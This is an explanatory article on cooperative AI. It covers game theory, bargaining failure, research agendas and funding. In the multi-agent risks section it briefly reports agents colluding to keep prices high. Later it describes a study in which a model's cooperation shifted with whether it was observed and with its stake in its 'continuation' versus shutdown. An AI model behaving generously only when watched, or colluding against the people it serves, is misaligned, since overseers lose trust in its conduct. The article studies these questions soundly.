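# Cooperative AI, and whether more cooperative AI systems reach Pareto-efficient outcomes

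## Games, efficiency and bargaining: the ideas needed

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Its core cases involve several people, or AI agents acting for them, whose interests partly agree and partly conflict. Negotiation is the clearest example.

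In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, and no human intervened once trading began. One agent advertised for a bicycle and said it could spend up to $100. Another offered an old folding bike for about $75. The buyer's agent pointed to the state of the tyres and latch and bid $55, the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In another version, a weaker model acting for the same seller sold the same buyer the bike for $38.

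Both negotiations ended in a sale, but they could have failed. If one agent had held out for $75 and the other for $55, the bike would have gone unsold, even though both people would have gained from a sale at $65. Much of the interest in cooperative AI is in whether more cooperative agents would reach less wasteful outcomes for the people they act for. Answering that question requires an exact definition of "waste", which game theory and welfare economics provide.

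A language-model agent is an AI system, built on a large language model, that takes actions such as posting or accepting an offer. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Economists such as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) use this term for the human side of the relationship.

Whether an outcome is Pareto-efficient depends on the principals' gains and losses, which an agent may misjudge. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books, each agent's only information about its principal came from a five-minute chat. The agents' rankings of the books agreed with their principals' on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Two agents can therefore make a trade that they both consider good but that leaves both principals with the wrong book.

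### Games and equilibria

A game is any situation in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, uses the simplest form, in which each player has a set of actions and all players choose once, at the same time. Each player has a payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of actions, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. Payoffs can represent money, but they don't have to.

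The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known game of this kind. Suppose that two traders have agreed to swap goods by post. Sending a parcel costs the sender 0.5, and receiving one is worth 1.5. Each trader can cooperate by sending the parcel or defect by keeping it. These costs and benefits produce exactly the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues give for the game (the first number in each cell belongs to the trader who chooses the row):

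| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A trader who defects by keeping their parcel gets 1.5 instead of 1 if the other trader sends theirs, and 0 instead of −0.5 if the other doesn't. Defecting gains 0.5 either way, so two traders who care only about their own payoffs and deal only once will both defect and get nothing.

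Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. Formally, uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every other action bᵢ available to it, where uᵢ is player i's payoff, aᵢ is its action and a₋ᵢ is the other players' actions. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either trader could raise its payoff from 1 to 1.5 by holding back the parcel.

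In a mixed-motive game, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Social dilemmas, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, are mixed-motive games in which each party gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

### Efficiency, joint welfare and fairness

Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, where the traders complete the swap, raises both traders' payoffs from 0 to 1. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is feasible, and the set of all such outcomes is the Pareto frontier. Mutual defection is therefore off the frontier, which shows that an equilibrium can be inefficient even though each party is doing the best it can given what the other is doing.

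If one trader sends a parcel and the other keeps theirs, the sender gets −0.5, their worst payoff in the table, and the defector gets 1.5, the most anyone can get. Yet this outcome is Pareto-efficient. The defector would get less in each of the other three cells, so no other outcome helps the sender without hurting the defector.

Joint welfare, the sum of the parties' payoffs, ranks the outcomes differently. It is 2 when both cooperate, 1 when only one does and 0 when neither does. The outcome with a lone cooperator is therefore on the Pareto frontier, yet it yields only half the joint welfare possible and splits it about as unequally as the game allows. It is also not a Pareto improvement on mutual defection, since the cooperator's payoff drops from 0 to −0.5. Agents that moved their principals from mutual defection to this outcome would replace an inefficient outcome with an efficient one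 but leave one principal worse off.

The gap can be much wider. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two equilibria, whose payoffs to the two parties are (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-efficient, because the second party loses a point in moving from (1, 11) to (15, 10). But (1, 11) has a joint welfare of 12 rather than 25, and its worse-off party gets 1 rather than 10. Hardly anyone would defend it as fair. If the parties swap places, (1, 11) becomes (11, 1), which is worse for both of them than (15, 10), so anyone who prefers (1, 11) must care which party gets the 11.

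Fairness has no single measure. It could mean equal payoffs or the best possible payoff for the worst-off party, and people who agree on the facts of a game can disagree over which to use. Pareto efficiency is popular partly because it avoids this disagreement. It also avoids a measurement problem that affects joint welfare. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, the paper that founded modern bargaining theory, pointed out that a person's preferences fix the numbers in a payoff function only up to a choice of scale. Multiplying one party's payoffs by ten leaves the same outcomes efficient, but it may change which outcome has the largest sum. Adding payoffs therefore assumes that a point for one party is worth as much as a point for the other. This assumption is at least easy to state when payoffs are sums of money.

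Whether an outcome is efficient also depends on what is feasible. If the traders can pay each other, the outcome in which only one cooperates is no longer efficient. Both could send their parcels, and the trader who would otherwise have been cheated could pay the other 0.75, keeping 0.25 and leaving the other with 1.75. Both would then have more than if only one had cooperated. When payments are possible and payoffs are in money, a deal like this can improve on any outcome that falls short of the highest joint welfare, so the efficient outcomes are the ones that maximize joint welfare. Without payments, an outcome can be efficient even if another has higher joint welfare.

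The opposite of a common-interest game is a two-player game, such as chess, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Every outcome of such a game is Pareto-efficient, so cooperation cannot help one player without hurting the other.

### Two games with more than one equilibrium

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the trouble is temptation. Two other games in Dafoe and colleagues isolate different troubles. The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

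| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

In the stag hunt, if one hunter goes for the stag, the other's best reply is to do the same. There are two equilibria in which neither hunter randomizes, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. Both hunters prefer the first, but doubt can keep them from reaching it. A hunter who thinks the other will go for the stag with probability p expects p − 1.2(1 − p) from joining in and 0 from hunting hare, so joining in is better only if p is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. Two hunters who each put that probability at 50% will both hunt hare. Talking beforehand can fix this, because a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed does best by following through.

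Chicken is less forgiving. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going:

| Chicken | Swerve | Keep going |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Keep going** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

A driver does better to swerve if the other keeps going, and to keep going if the other swerves. The game again has two equilibria in definite actions, but the drivers rank them in opposite order because each wants to be the one who keeps going. Talk helps less than in the Stag Hunt because both drivers would say they mean to keep going, and neither would have much reason to believe the other.

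All three outcomes without a crash are Pareto-efficient and have a joint welfare of 2, so a driver who cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer one. But if each driver privately tosses a coin to decide, which is also an equilibrium of this game, they crash one time in four and average 0.75 each. If they instead both see a single coin, with heads for one to swerve and tails for the other, they never crash and average 1 each. The drivers are equally selfish and equally random in both cases, but the shared coin coordinates their choices.

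### Bargaining problems and bargaining failure

Chicken is a simple example of a bargaining problem, a situation with several Pareto-efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently. Stastny and colleagues also require these outcomes to be equilibria, which excludes the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma because none of its efficient outcomes is an equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives negotiations over climate change, nuclear proliferation and military disputes as examples of real bargaining problems. The paper is about AI systems that can condition their decisions on one another's inner workings.

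*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains in plain terms the standard mathematical description of bargaining. This description consists of the set S of all payoff combinations that some agreement would produce, and the disagreement point d, which gives each party's payoff if they reach no agreement. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can cause disagreement by walking away. No party that understands its position will therefore accept less than its payoff at d, and the serious candidates for agreement are the points on the Pareto frontier that give everyone at least that much. For example, a trader who can keep the parcel and get 0 will never consent to be the lone cooperator at −0.5, even if that outcome is efficient.

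If the folding bike was worth $30 to the seller and $100 to the buyer, both would gain from a sale at any price between those amounts, and their gains would add up to $70. Without a deal, neither would gain anything. Every price in that range is Pareto-efficient, because changing it to give one of them another dollar would take a dollar from the other. On these figures, the sale at $65 gave each of them $35, and the sale at $38 gave the seller $8 and the buyer $62. Both sales were efficient, so more cooperative agents could only have moved money from one colleague to the other.

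A bargaining failure is an outcome that every party likes less than some other feasible outcome. If the agents had walked away without trading the bike, that would have been a bargaining failure. But if the seller had valued the bike at $80 and the buyer at $60, no price would have suited both, and walking away would have been efficient. An observer therefore cannot tell whether a breakdown in talks was a bargaining failure without knowing what the parties wanted.

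Parties can also fail while agreeing. Nash illustrated his theory with two people, Bill and Jack, who have goods to barter and no money:

| Item | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

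Suppose Bill and Jack swap only the book for the pen. Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3, and both may be pleased. But if Bill had traded the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife, he would have gained 12 and Jack 5. The smaller swap was therefore a bargaining failure, even though it was a Pareto improvement on no deal.

Nash's theory selects the larger swap because it gives the highest product of the two gains, 60. But the sum of the gains is higher if Bill keeps his ball, which he values more than Jack does. The gains are then 14 and 4, and joint welfare rises from 17 to 18. Both swaps are efficient, but Bill prefers the one in which he keeps the ball, and Jack prefers the other. They could spend a long time arguing over which to choose, or fail to trade at all.

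Nash assumed that bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed of each other's preferences. He also required that no other feasible outcome be better for both than the solution, which rules out bargaining failure from the start. The usual defence of this condition, Kıbrıs reports, is that rational negotiators will not stop at an agreement they could all improve on. Real negotiators, human or artificial, seldom meet the assumptions behind this defence. In the bicycle sale, the buyer's agent had announced its budget to the whole market, but the seller's agent did not name a lowest price. Missing information of this kind is one cause of bargaining failure.

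## The Cooperative AI research agenda

An agent that can work out what the other side wants is more likely to find a deal that suits both. In December 2020 Dafoe and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, argued that AI researchers had paid too little attention to skills of this kind. AI's best-known successes in multiplayer games had come in backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft. In these games one side's gain is the other's loss, so an agent can master them without ever having an opportunity to cooperate.

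Researchers had good reasons to begin with two-player zero-sum games, where the payoffs always add up to zero. If both players choose the strategy with the best worst case, they are in a Nash equilibrium, and each is guaranteed a certain average payoff whatever the other does. If the game has several equilibria, it makes no difference which one each player has in mind. These guarantees don't carry over to mixed-motive games. In Chicken, if each driver has in mind the equilibrium where they keep going and the other swerves, they will crash.

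Dafoe and colleagues also thought that games of pure conflict were rare. If two players have two actions each and only rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives two of them a reason to work together, if only against the third. But the number of possible games of each kind doesn't show how often people face them, and Dafoe and colleagues said only that they believed pure conflict was rare in real life.

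To measure the imbalance in research, they used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on multi-agent problems by the kind of game involved, then looked at which kinds other papers cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to conflict-only games, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Keywords are a crude way to classify papers, and even in machine learning these games drew only a minority of the citations, but their share was several times higher than in the other fields. Research on conflict-only games has also been useful for other kinds of game, since an algorithm developed for poker later improved results in mixed-motive games.

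The authors proposed a new field as a remedy. They described it as a bet that people scattered across AI, economics and political science would make more progress with a shared problem and vocabulary. The field would cover tools that help people cooperate, such as machine translation, as well as AI agents that cooperate themselves. They wanted it to have a precise scope because they feared that "cooperative AI" would otherwise become a loose synonym for trustworthy or beneficial AI.

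### Four capabilities

A cooperative capability is something an agent can do that helps cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues grouped these capabilities under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and used small games to show why an agent might need more than one of them.

Understanding means taking into account the consequences of one's actions, how others will behave, and the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. In one example, two researchers must each choose a problem to work on, C or D. The first is happy with either problem as long as they work together. The second prefers C whatever the first chooses. If both choose C, each gets 1. If both choose D, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. If the first chooses D and the second chooses C, the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.5. If the first chooses C and the second chooses D, the first gets −0.1 and the second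 gets 0.

Suppose the first researcher doesn't know which problem the second wants to work on and considers C and D equally likely. Choosing C then has an expected payoff of 0.45 and choosing D one of 0.5, so the first researcher picks D, ends up working alone and gets nothing, while the second gets 0.5. Had the first known the second's preference, both would have chosen C and got 1. Neither researcher is tempted to cheat, so the loss comes entirely from the first not knowing what the second wants.

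Yet the research agenda also points out that understanding can destroy cooperation. Suppose the two traders from the Prisoner's Dilemma will swap parcels exactly three times. A trader who knows that the third swap is the last has no future dealings to protect, and so will defect in it. If each trader also knows that the other knows this, both expect to be cheated in the third swap whatever they do, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second. One more level of this knowledge removes the reason to cooperate in the first. Traders who reasoned less deeply could cooperate for a while, and if they cooperated in all three swaps, each would get 3 instead of 0.

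In general, cooperation unravels back to the first round only if this mutual knowledge is at least as many levels deep as there are rounds. Something similar may happen in practice. Dafoe and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave more to a common pool when they had to decide quickly, which suggests that many people cooperate by default and think of defecting only on reflection. An AI agent that is better at modelling its partner could therefore leave both worse off, even if neither intends harm.

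Communication matters in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters who understand the game perfectly can still both hunt hare unless one announces "stag" and the other believes it. It can fail in Chicken, where a driver can pretend not to hear or believe the other's announcement, and two drivers may still collide even with unlimited time to talk.

Even parties with identical interests need some common ground before they can understand each other's messages. Scuba divers, for example, use a small set of hand signs, each with one exact meaning. In 2020, establishing common ground looked like a serious obstacle for AI agents, because the codes they developed among themselves in training usually lacked basic features of human language, such as building complex meanings out of simpler ones. Agents like those in Project Deal now bargain in ordinary English, but a shared language doesn't give either side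 a reason to be honest about the worst price it would accept.

Understanding and communication are not enough to secure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both traders know all the payoffs, and each still gains 0.5 by keeping the parcel, whatever the other has promised. A conditional commitment would help. This is a binding promise to act in a certain way only if the other party does its part. If one trader is bound to send a parcel if and only if the other does, the other gets 1 for sending and 0 for keeping. An unconditional promise to send would hurt the trader who made it, because the other could then keep their own parcel and collect 1.5.

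Conditional commitments are powerful but hard to build, since they bind a party to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise, so no state has to act alone.

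Commitment can also go wrong. In Chicken, a driver who can commit to keep going will force the other to swerve. This prevents a crash, but the committed driver gets 1.5 and the other gets only 0.5. If both drivers commit before either learns what the other has done, they crash and get nothing.

Understanding, communication and commitment are mostly skills of individual agents, while institutions belong to a group. In this agenda, institutions include conventions such as which side of the road to drive on, norms that people enforce by disapproving of violations, and formal rules and courts. An institution can change the game its members are playing, and one simple way is to make the game repeat.

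Suppose that after every swap there is a probability δ that the same two traders will deal again, and that each permanently stops sending parcels once the other has cheated. The traders never know which swap will be the last, so they can't reason backwards from it. Cooperating throughout gives an expected payoff of 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), while cheating gives 1.5 immediately and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore better whenever δ is above 1/3. A marketplace that publishes ratings can also sustain cooperation between traders who will never meet twice, because a trader who cheats one partner loses others.

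Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If both traders expect to be cheated, they can go on defecting forever, and neither gains by being the only one to send a parcel. Dafoe and colleagues argued for starting the research early partly because they feared that the first widely used AI systems would settle into such poor conventions, which later systems could not easily leave. They also cited a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

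### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Much AI safety research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to want what its principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" coordination problem, because one party, the human, has clear priority over the other. They focus mainly on "horizontal" coordination between several principals whose preferences all count.

The folding bike example shows why solving the first problem doesn't solve the second. If the buyer's agent and the seller's agent each want exactly what their principals want, both are aligned, but they still disagree about the price. If anything, a perfectly loyal agent has more reason to hold out for a better offer than a less loyal one.

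The agenda therefore takes the parties' basic preferences as given, partly because alignment researchers already study how to shape an AI system's preferences. Researchers also need fixed preferences to judge whether a group has found a way to improve its joint welfare, because preferences determine what counts as an improvement for each member. If preferences could be changed, making one side content with less would count as a solution to any bargaining problem.

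In practice the two problems are hard to separate. The book-trading agents in Project Swap ranked their principals' books little better than chance. This was a vertical problem, and it would have led to poor trades even if the negotiation had been flawless. A person's preferences may be given, but a developer decides how much an AI agent cares about the other party. A research programme that studies only agents' capabilities and treats their preferences as fixed leaves out that decision.

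### From better cooperation to safer interaction

In May 2021 Dafoe and a partly different group of co-authors made the case to a wider scientific readership in a comment in *Nature*. *Cooperative AI* (2021) called on scientists to reconceive AI as "deeply social". It pointed out that digital assistants and recommendation algorithms were dealing with billions of people while understanding little about them, and that self-driving cars were still novices at coordinating with pedestrians, other cars and their own operators. The comment gave more prominence to relations between people and machines than the 2020 paper had, including some that were vertical in that paper's terms, such as the relation between a car and its operator.

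The agenda also attracted funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, started in 2021 with $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry). According to the foundation's *Announcements*, its first major grant was $500,000 for a new laboratory under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Center promised the laboratory another $3 million. The foundation later funded a 2023 contest that addressed the complaint about zero-sum games by having entrants build agents that had to bargain and coordinate with unfamiliar partners in mixed-motive scenarios. The contest received 672 submissions from 117 teams.

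The 2020 paper asked whether some capabilities help cooperation more than they help coercion. The Cooperative AI Foundation turned this question into a grantmaking principle called "differential progress". It prefers research on skills likely to raise welfare in many settings over research on skills that also make it easier to deceive or threaten people. The principle is awkward to apply because the Foundation's own examples of skills that can also do harm are understanding other agents and making commitments, two of the four capabilities the agenda is based on.

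In *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Conitzer and Oesterheld proposed a game theory for highly advanced AI agents, which differ in some ways from the agents that game theorists usually study. A negotiator can't copy a human opponent, practice against the copy and read its thoughts beforehand, but some of this becomes possible with software. Agents that could inspect each other's code might also be able to trust promises that people would have to back with a contract. Dafoe and colleagues had mentioned such ideas briefly, but most of their discussion started from how people cooperate. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Conitzer criticized AI's traditional notion of an agent as too anthropomorphic, and asked how the differences between machines and people might help to avoid tragedies such as the overuse of a shared resource.

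By 2025 the emphasis had moved to how groups of AI agents can fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Foundation, distinguished three kinds of failure. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, such as when two cars trying to avoid a collision swerve into each other. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and includes bargaining failure. Collusion is cooperation among agents when other people want them to compete, such as when sellers' agents work together to keep prices high.

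Dafoe and colleagues had treated collusion as a possible downside of research that they expected to be beneficial if its gains were large and widely shared. Hammond and colleagues treated it as a failure on par with miscoordination and conflict. This matters for any claim about more cooperative AI, because the skills that reduce those two failures could make collusion more common.

The report also describes seven risk factors, which can overlap and which may not be a complete list:

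| Risk factor | How it can lead to failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One party knows something that another doesn't, so they miss a deal or one deceives the other |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour agents with harmful dispositions or abilities |
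| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that keep adapting to one another create feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Parties can't make believable promises, or they make believable threats |
| Emergent agency | A group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has alone |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents at once, or one compromised agent exposes others |

These factors can contribute to more than one of the three failures. Private information, for example, can cause miscoordination between agents with a common goal or conflict between agents with opposing ones. Two rows of the table, on information and on commitment, continue the 2020 agenda almost unchanged. Most of the others concern problems of whole populations of agents, which could affect even a highly skilled negotiator. Hammond and colleagues also restated the case for horizontal coordination as a safety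 warning that aligning each agent with its own principal will not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) acknowledged that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged. By August 2026 the foundation was publishing lessons from recent safety incidents involving several agents.

The largest funding call so far follows the same shift. On June 11, 2026, the Foundation, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British government's research agency ARIA announced a fund of up to $10 million, with support from Google's charitable arm. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that the work is needed because most safety evaluations examine models in isolation, while millions of agents from different organisations will soon be dealing with one another. The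 Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026) offers grants of up to $1 million over one or two years for realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems, and methods of oversight.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) excludes AI that helps people cooperate with one another, which was half of the original plan. It also excludes work that improves agents' general cooperative capabilities without a clear safety motive, and work that makes individual agents more cooperative without testing the effect on the whole system. Simple repeated games are excluded too, unless researchers can show how the results would carry over to realistic agents.

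Exclusion from one call does not show that the research lacks value, and Schmidt Sciences notes that other channels already support some of the excluded topics. The Foundation still supports work close to the 2020 agenda. Tewolde, one of its doctoral fellows, set out a plan in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026) for comparing the mechanisms that sustain cooperation among language-model agents, building on the CoopEval benchmark of social dilemmas. But the organisers' demand for system-level tests is a serious criticism of any study that finds two agents cooperating and does not test the wider system.

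The call had a deadline of August 8, and the partners expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists the call as closed and names no recipients.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has meanwhile been reconsidering its purpose. *Chief Executive Officer* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026), the recruitment notice for its first head, describes the mission as making sure that people can "understand and control the extent to which those AI systems cooperate", a more guarded aim than making the systems better at cooperating. It adds that even the Foundation's "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might need to evolve. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute would take the job, starting in October.

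## What "more cooperative" means, and the argument that it prevents bargaining failure

People call an agent that trades on someone's behalf "cooperative" when its negotiations usually end well for both sides, when it is good at finding deals that suit both, or when it tends to keep promises and care how the other side fares. Whether more cooperative AI systems would avoid bargaining failure depends on which meaning they intend.

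### Outcome, capability and propensity

If "cooperative" describes an outcome, cooperative agents avoid bargaining failure by definition. Suppose a researcher watches ten agents negotiate and labels the ones that most often reach Pareto-efficient deals "cooperative". It is then true that cooperative agents reach more Pareto-efficient deals, but no experiment could have shown otherwise.

An outcome also depends on every agent involved, so a developer can't guarantee it by designing only one of them. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on how artificial agents learn in social dilemmas, proposes Pareto efficiency as a goal for learning algorithms but notes that any such result depends on the opponent. An agent that trades well with a copy of itself may fail to reach a deal with a partner that never changes its price.

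To test the claim, researchers need to describe the agents without mentioning how the bargaining ends. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes cooperative capabilities from propensities, which are what a system tends to do. Working out which book a trading partner wants is a cooperative capability. Keeping a promise when breaking it would benefit the agent is a cooperative propensity. An agent can have either without the other. For example, an agent that can work out what its partner wants may use that knowledge to bluff, and an honest agent may be unable to prove that it is honest.

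The Foundation also points out that the same propensity can help in one setting and harm in another, and gives punitiveness as an example. Readiness to punish cheating can keep two traders honest for years, but it can also start a feud if one of them mistakes a lost parcel for cheating.

### What caring about the other side achieves

The simplest model of a cooperative propensity is a weight w that an agent gives to the other party's payoff. The agent maximizes its own payoff plus w times the other's, so a weight of 0 makes it selfish and a weight of 1 makes it value both payoffs equally.

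In the traders' Prisoner's Dilemma, sending a parcel lowers the sender's payoff by 0.5 and raises the recipient's by 1.5. An agent that puts weight w on the other trader's payoff therefore values sending at 1.5w − 0.5, whatever the other trader does. It prefers to send if w is above 1/3 and is indifferent at exactly 1/3. Two agents with w above 1/3 will both send, and each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

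The threshold depends on the payoffs. Let R be the payoff to each player if both cooperate and P the payoff if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) shows that cooperating becomes the best reply to a cooperator once w exceeds (T − R)/(R − S). Against a defector, the threshold is (P − S)/(T − P) (Hashidate, 2026, *Social Preferences and Cooperation*). Both thresholds are 1/3 with the traders' payoffs, but they differ in other versions of the game.

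Suppose that a trader gains only 1.2 instead of 1.5 by cheating, and loses 1 instead of 0.5 when cheated. The weight an agent must give its partner's payoff to prefer cooperating is now 0.1 if the partner cooperates and about 0.83 if the partner defects. An agent with a weight of 0.5 values cooperating with a cooperator at 1.5 and cheating it at 0.7, so it prefers to cooperate. Against a defector, it values cooperating at −0.4 and defecting at 0, so it prefers to defect. Altruism has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which the agent will cooperate only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its partner will too.

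Two agents can both care enough about each other to cooperate and still both defect, because neither expects the other to cooperate. Hashidate proves a more general version of this for players who don't know how altruistic their partners are. When the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit, there can be one equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and another in which nobody does, even with the same payoffs and the same accurate beliefs about how altruistic people tend to be. Players who doubt their own beliefs may also stop cooperating, even when those beliefs are right.

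Caring can also leave an agent open to exploitation in the original game. An agent with a weight above 1/3 will send its parcel to a trader it knows will cheat, leaving its principal with −0.5. This outcome is Pareto-efficient, so a study that measured only efficiency would count it as a success. For this reason, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism, and it expects few people to deploy an agent so easy to exploit.

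As a remedy, Baumann proposed that the agent estimate from the partner's actions how much weight the partner gives to others, then adopt the same weight or a slightly higher one. A partner that cheats would soon face an agent about as selfish as itself. Baumann did not test the method, and noted that an agent that misunderstands the situation could mistake cooperation for defection.

In other games no shared weight is enough. Two friends want to spend the afternoon together but can't contact each other. The first prefers the park and the second prefers the museum:

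| Meeting game | Park | Museum |
|---|---|---|
| **Park** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Museum** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either place, so each goes where it would rather meet. If both are selfish, the first goes to the park and the second to the museum, and both get 0. If each gives its own payoff a weight of 1 and the other's a weight w above 1, the first values meeting at the museum at 1 + 2w, which is more than the 2 + w at which it values meeting at the park. The first therefore goes to the museum, the second goes to the park for the same reason, and both again get 0. If w is exactly 1, each values both meeting places at 3 and has no reason to prefer either. If they then toss separate coins to decide, they miss each other half the time.

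Two friends would meet if one were selfish and the other devoted, because both would go to the selfish one's favourite place. But a phone call or a standing arrangement would let them meet whatever their temperaments.

Private information can also limit what altruism achieves. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) adds altruism to several models of trade. In these models, low levels of altruism change the results little, and only high levels restore efficiency. When buyers differ in how much they value a good, even very altruistic traders can end up in an equilibrium that excludes the buyers who value it least.

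In larger groups, altruism can even make outcomes worse. In congestion games, players choose among shared resources, such as roads, that get slower as more people use them. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (2013) describes earlier findings that the equilibria of these games become less efficient as the players become more altruistic. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) compares the welfare of populations that mix altruists and selfish agents with that of a wholly selfish population. Adding altruists can lower welfare only if there are enough of them and the welfare function is convex, which roughly means that each additional cooperator adds more to total welfare than the one before.

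Recent tests give some idea of how much weight AI models put on other agents' payoffs. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, placed three models in a simulated economy where each agent earned credits to pay for its upkeep and shut down if it ran out. The models chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to themselves and to another agent. Claude Fable 5.1 generally treated a credit for another agent as worth one of its own, a weight of about 1, and its choices changed little when it was told that future partners would see them. GPT Sol 5.6 gave the same weight to agents that the prompt called its "continuation" or "fork", or described as having similar goals. It gave less weight to others, but became more generous when its choices were public.

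Perrault and Wilder conclude that similar cooperative behaviour can have different causes, which matters when incentives change. An agent that is generous for the sake of its reputation may stop when nobody is watching. They also found that small changes in wording could have large effects. GPT Sol often accepted its own shutdown in exchange for 10,000 extra credits for its "continuation" but almost never for its "fork", although the prompts otherwise described the two identically. They warn that such results may not predict behaviour in new settings. Even a stable weight of 1, which is more than enough for the traders' dilemma, would give two agents in the meeting game no reason to pick the same place.

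### The argument and its four premises

The case for using cooperative AI to prevent bargaining failure has four premises:

1. Bargaining failure is costly to every party.
2. It has a small number of causes.
3. More cooperative systems remove those causes.
4. Capable AI systems will not all become cooperative unaided.

If the first three are true, more cooperative systems would waste less, and everyone could gain from that. The fourth is the reason anyone needs to work on the problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* examines a similar condition for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. If every AGI that could start a costly conflict could also avoid it, technical work on preventing conflict would change nothing.

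The Center notes that a field that takes preferences as given might still lead to agents that care about others. Two selfish principals might both gain from promising to use such agents, and research that made those promises believable would improve the principals' own ability to cooperate.

### When failure is costly, and to whom

The best-known defence of the first premise comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when fighting is expensive for both. In his example, two parties divide $100. They can keep whatever split they agree on, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Each expects 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

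More generally, suppose one side would win a fight with probability p, and fighting leaves the two sides worse off by shares a and b of the prize. Both then prefer to fighting any split that gives the first side between p − a and p + b. This range is a + b wide, so the more destructive the fight, the more agreements both sides would prefer to it. Similarly, when a bicycle goes unsold even though the buyer values it more than the seller does, both would have preferred a sale at a price between their valuations.

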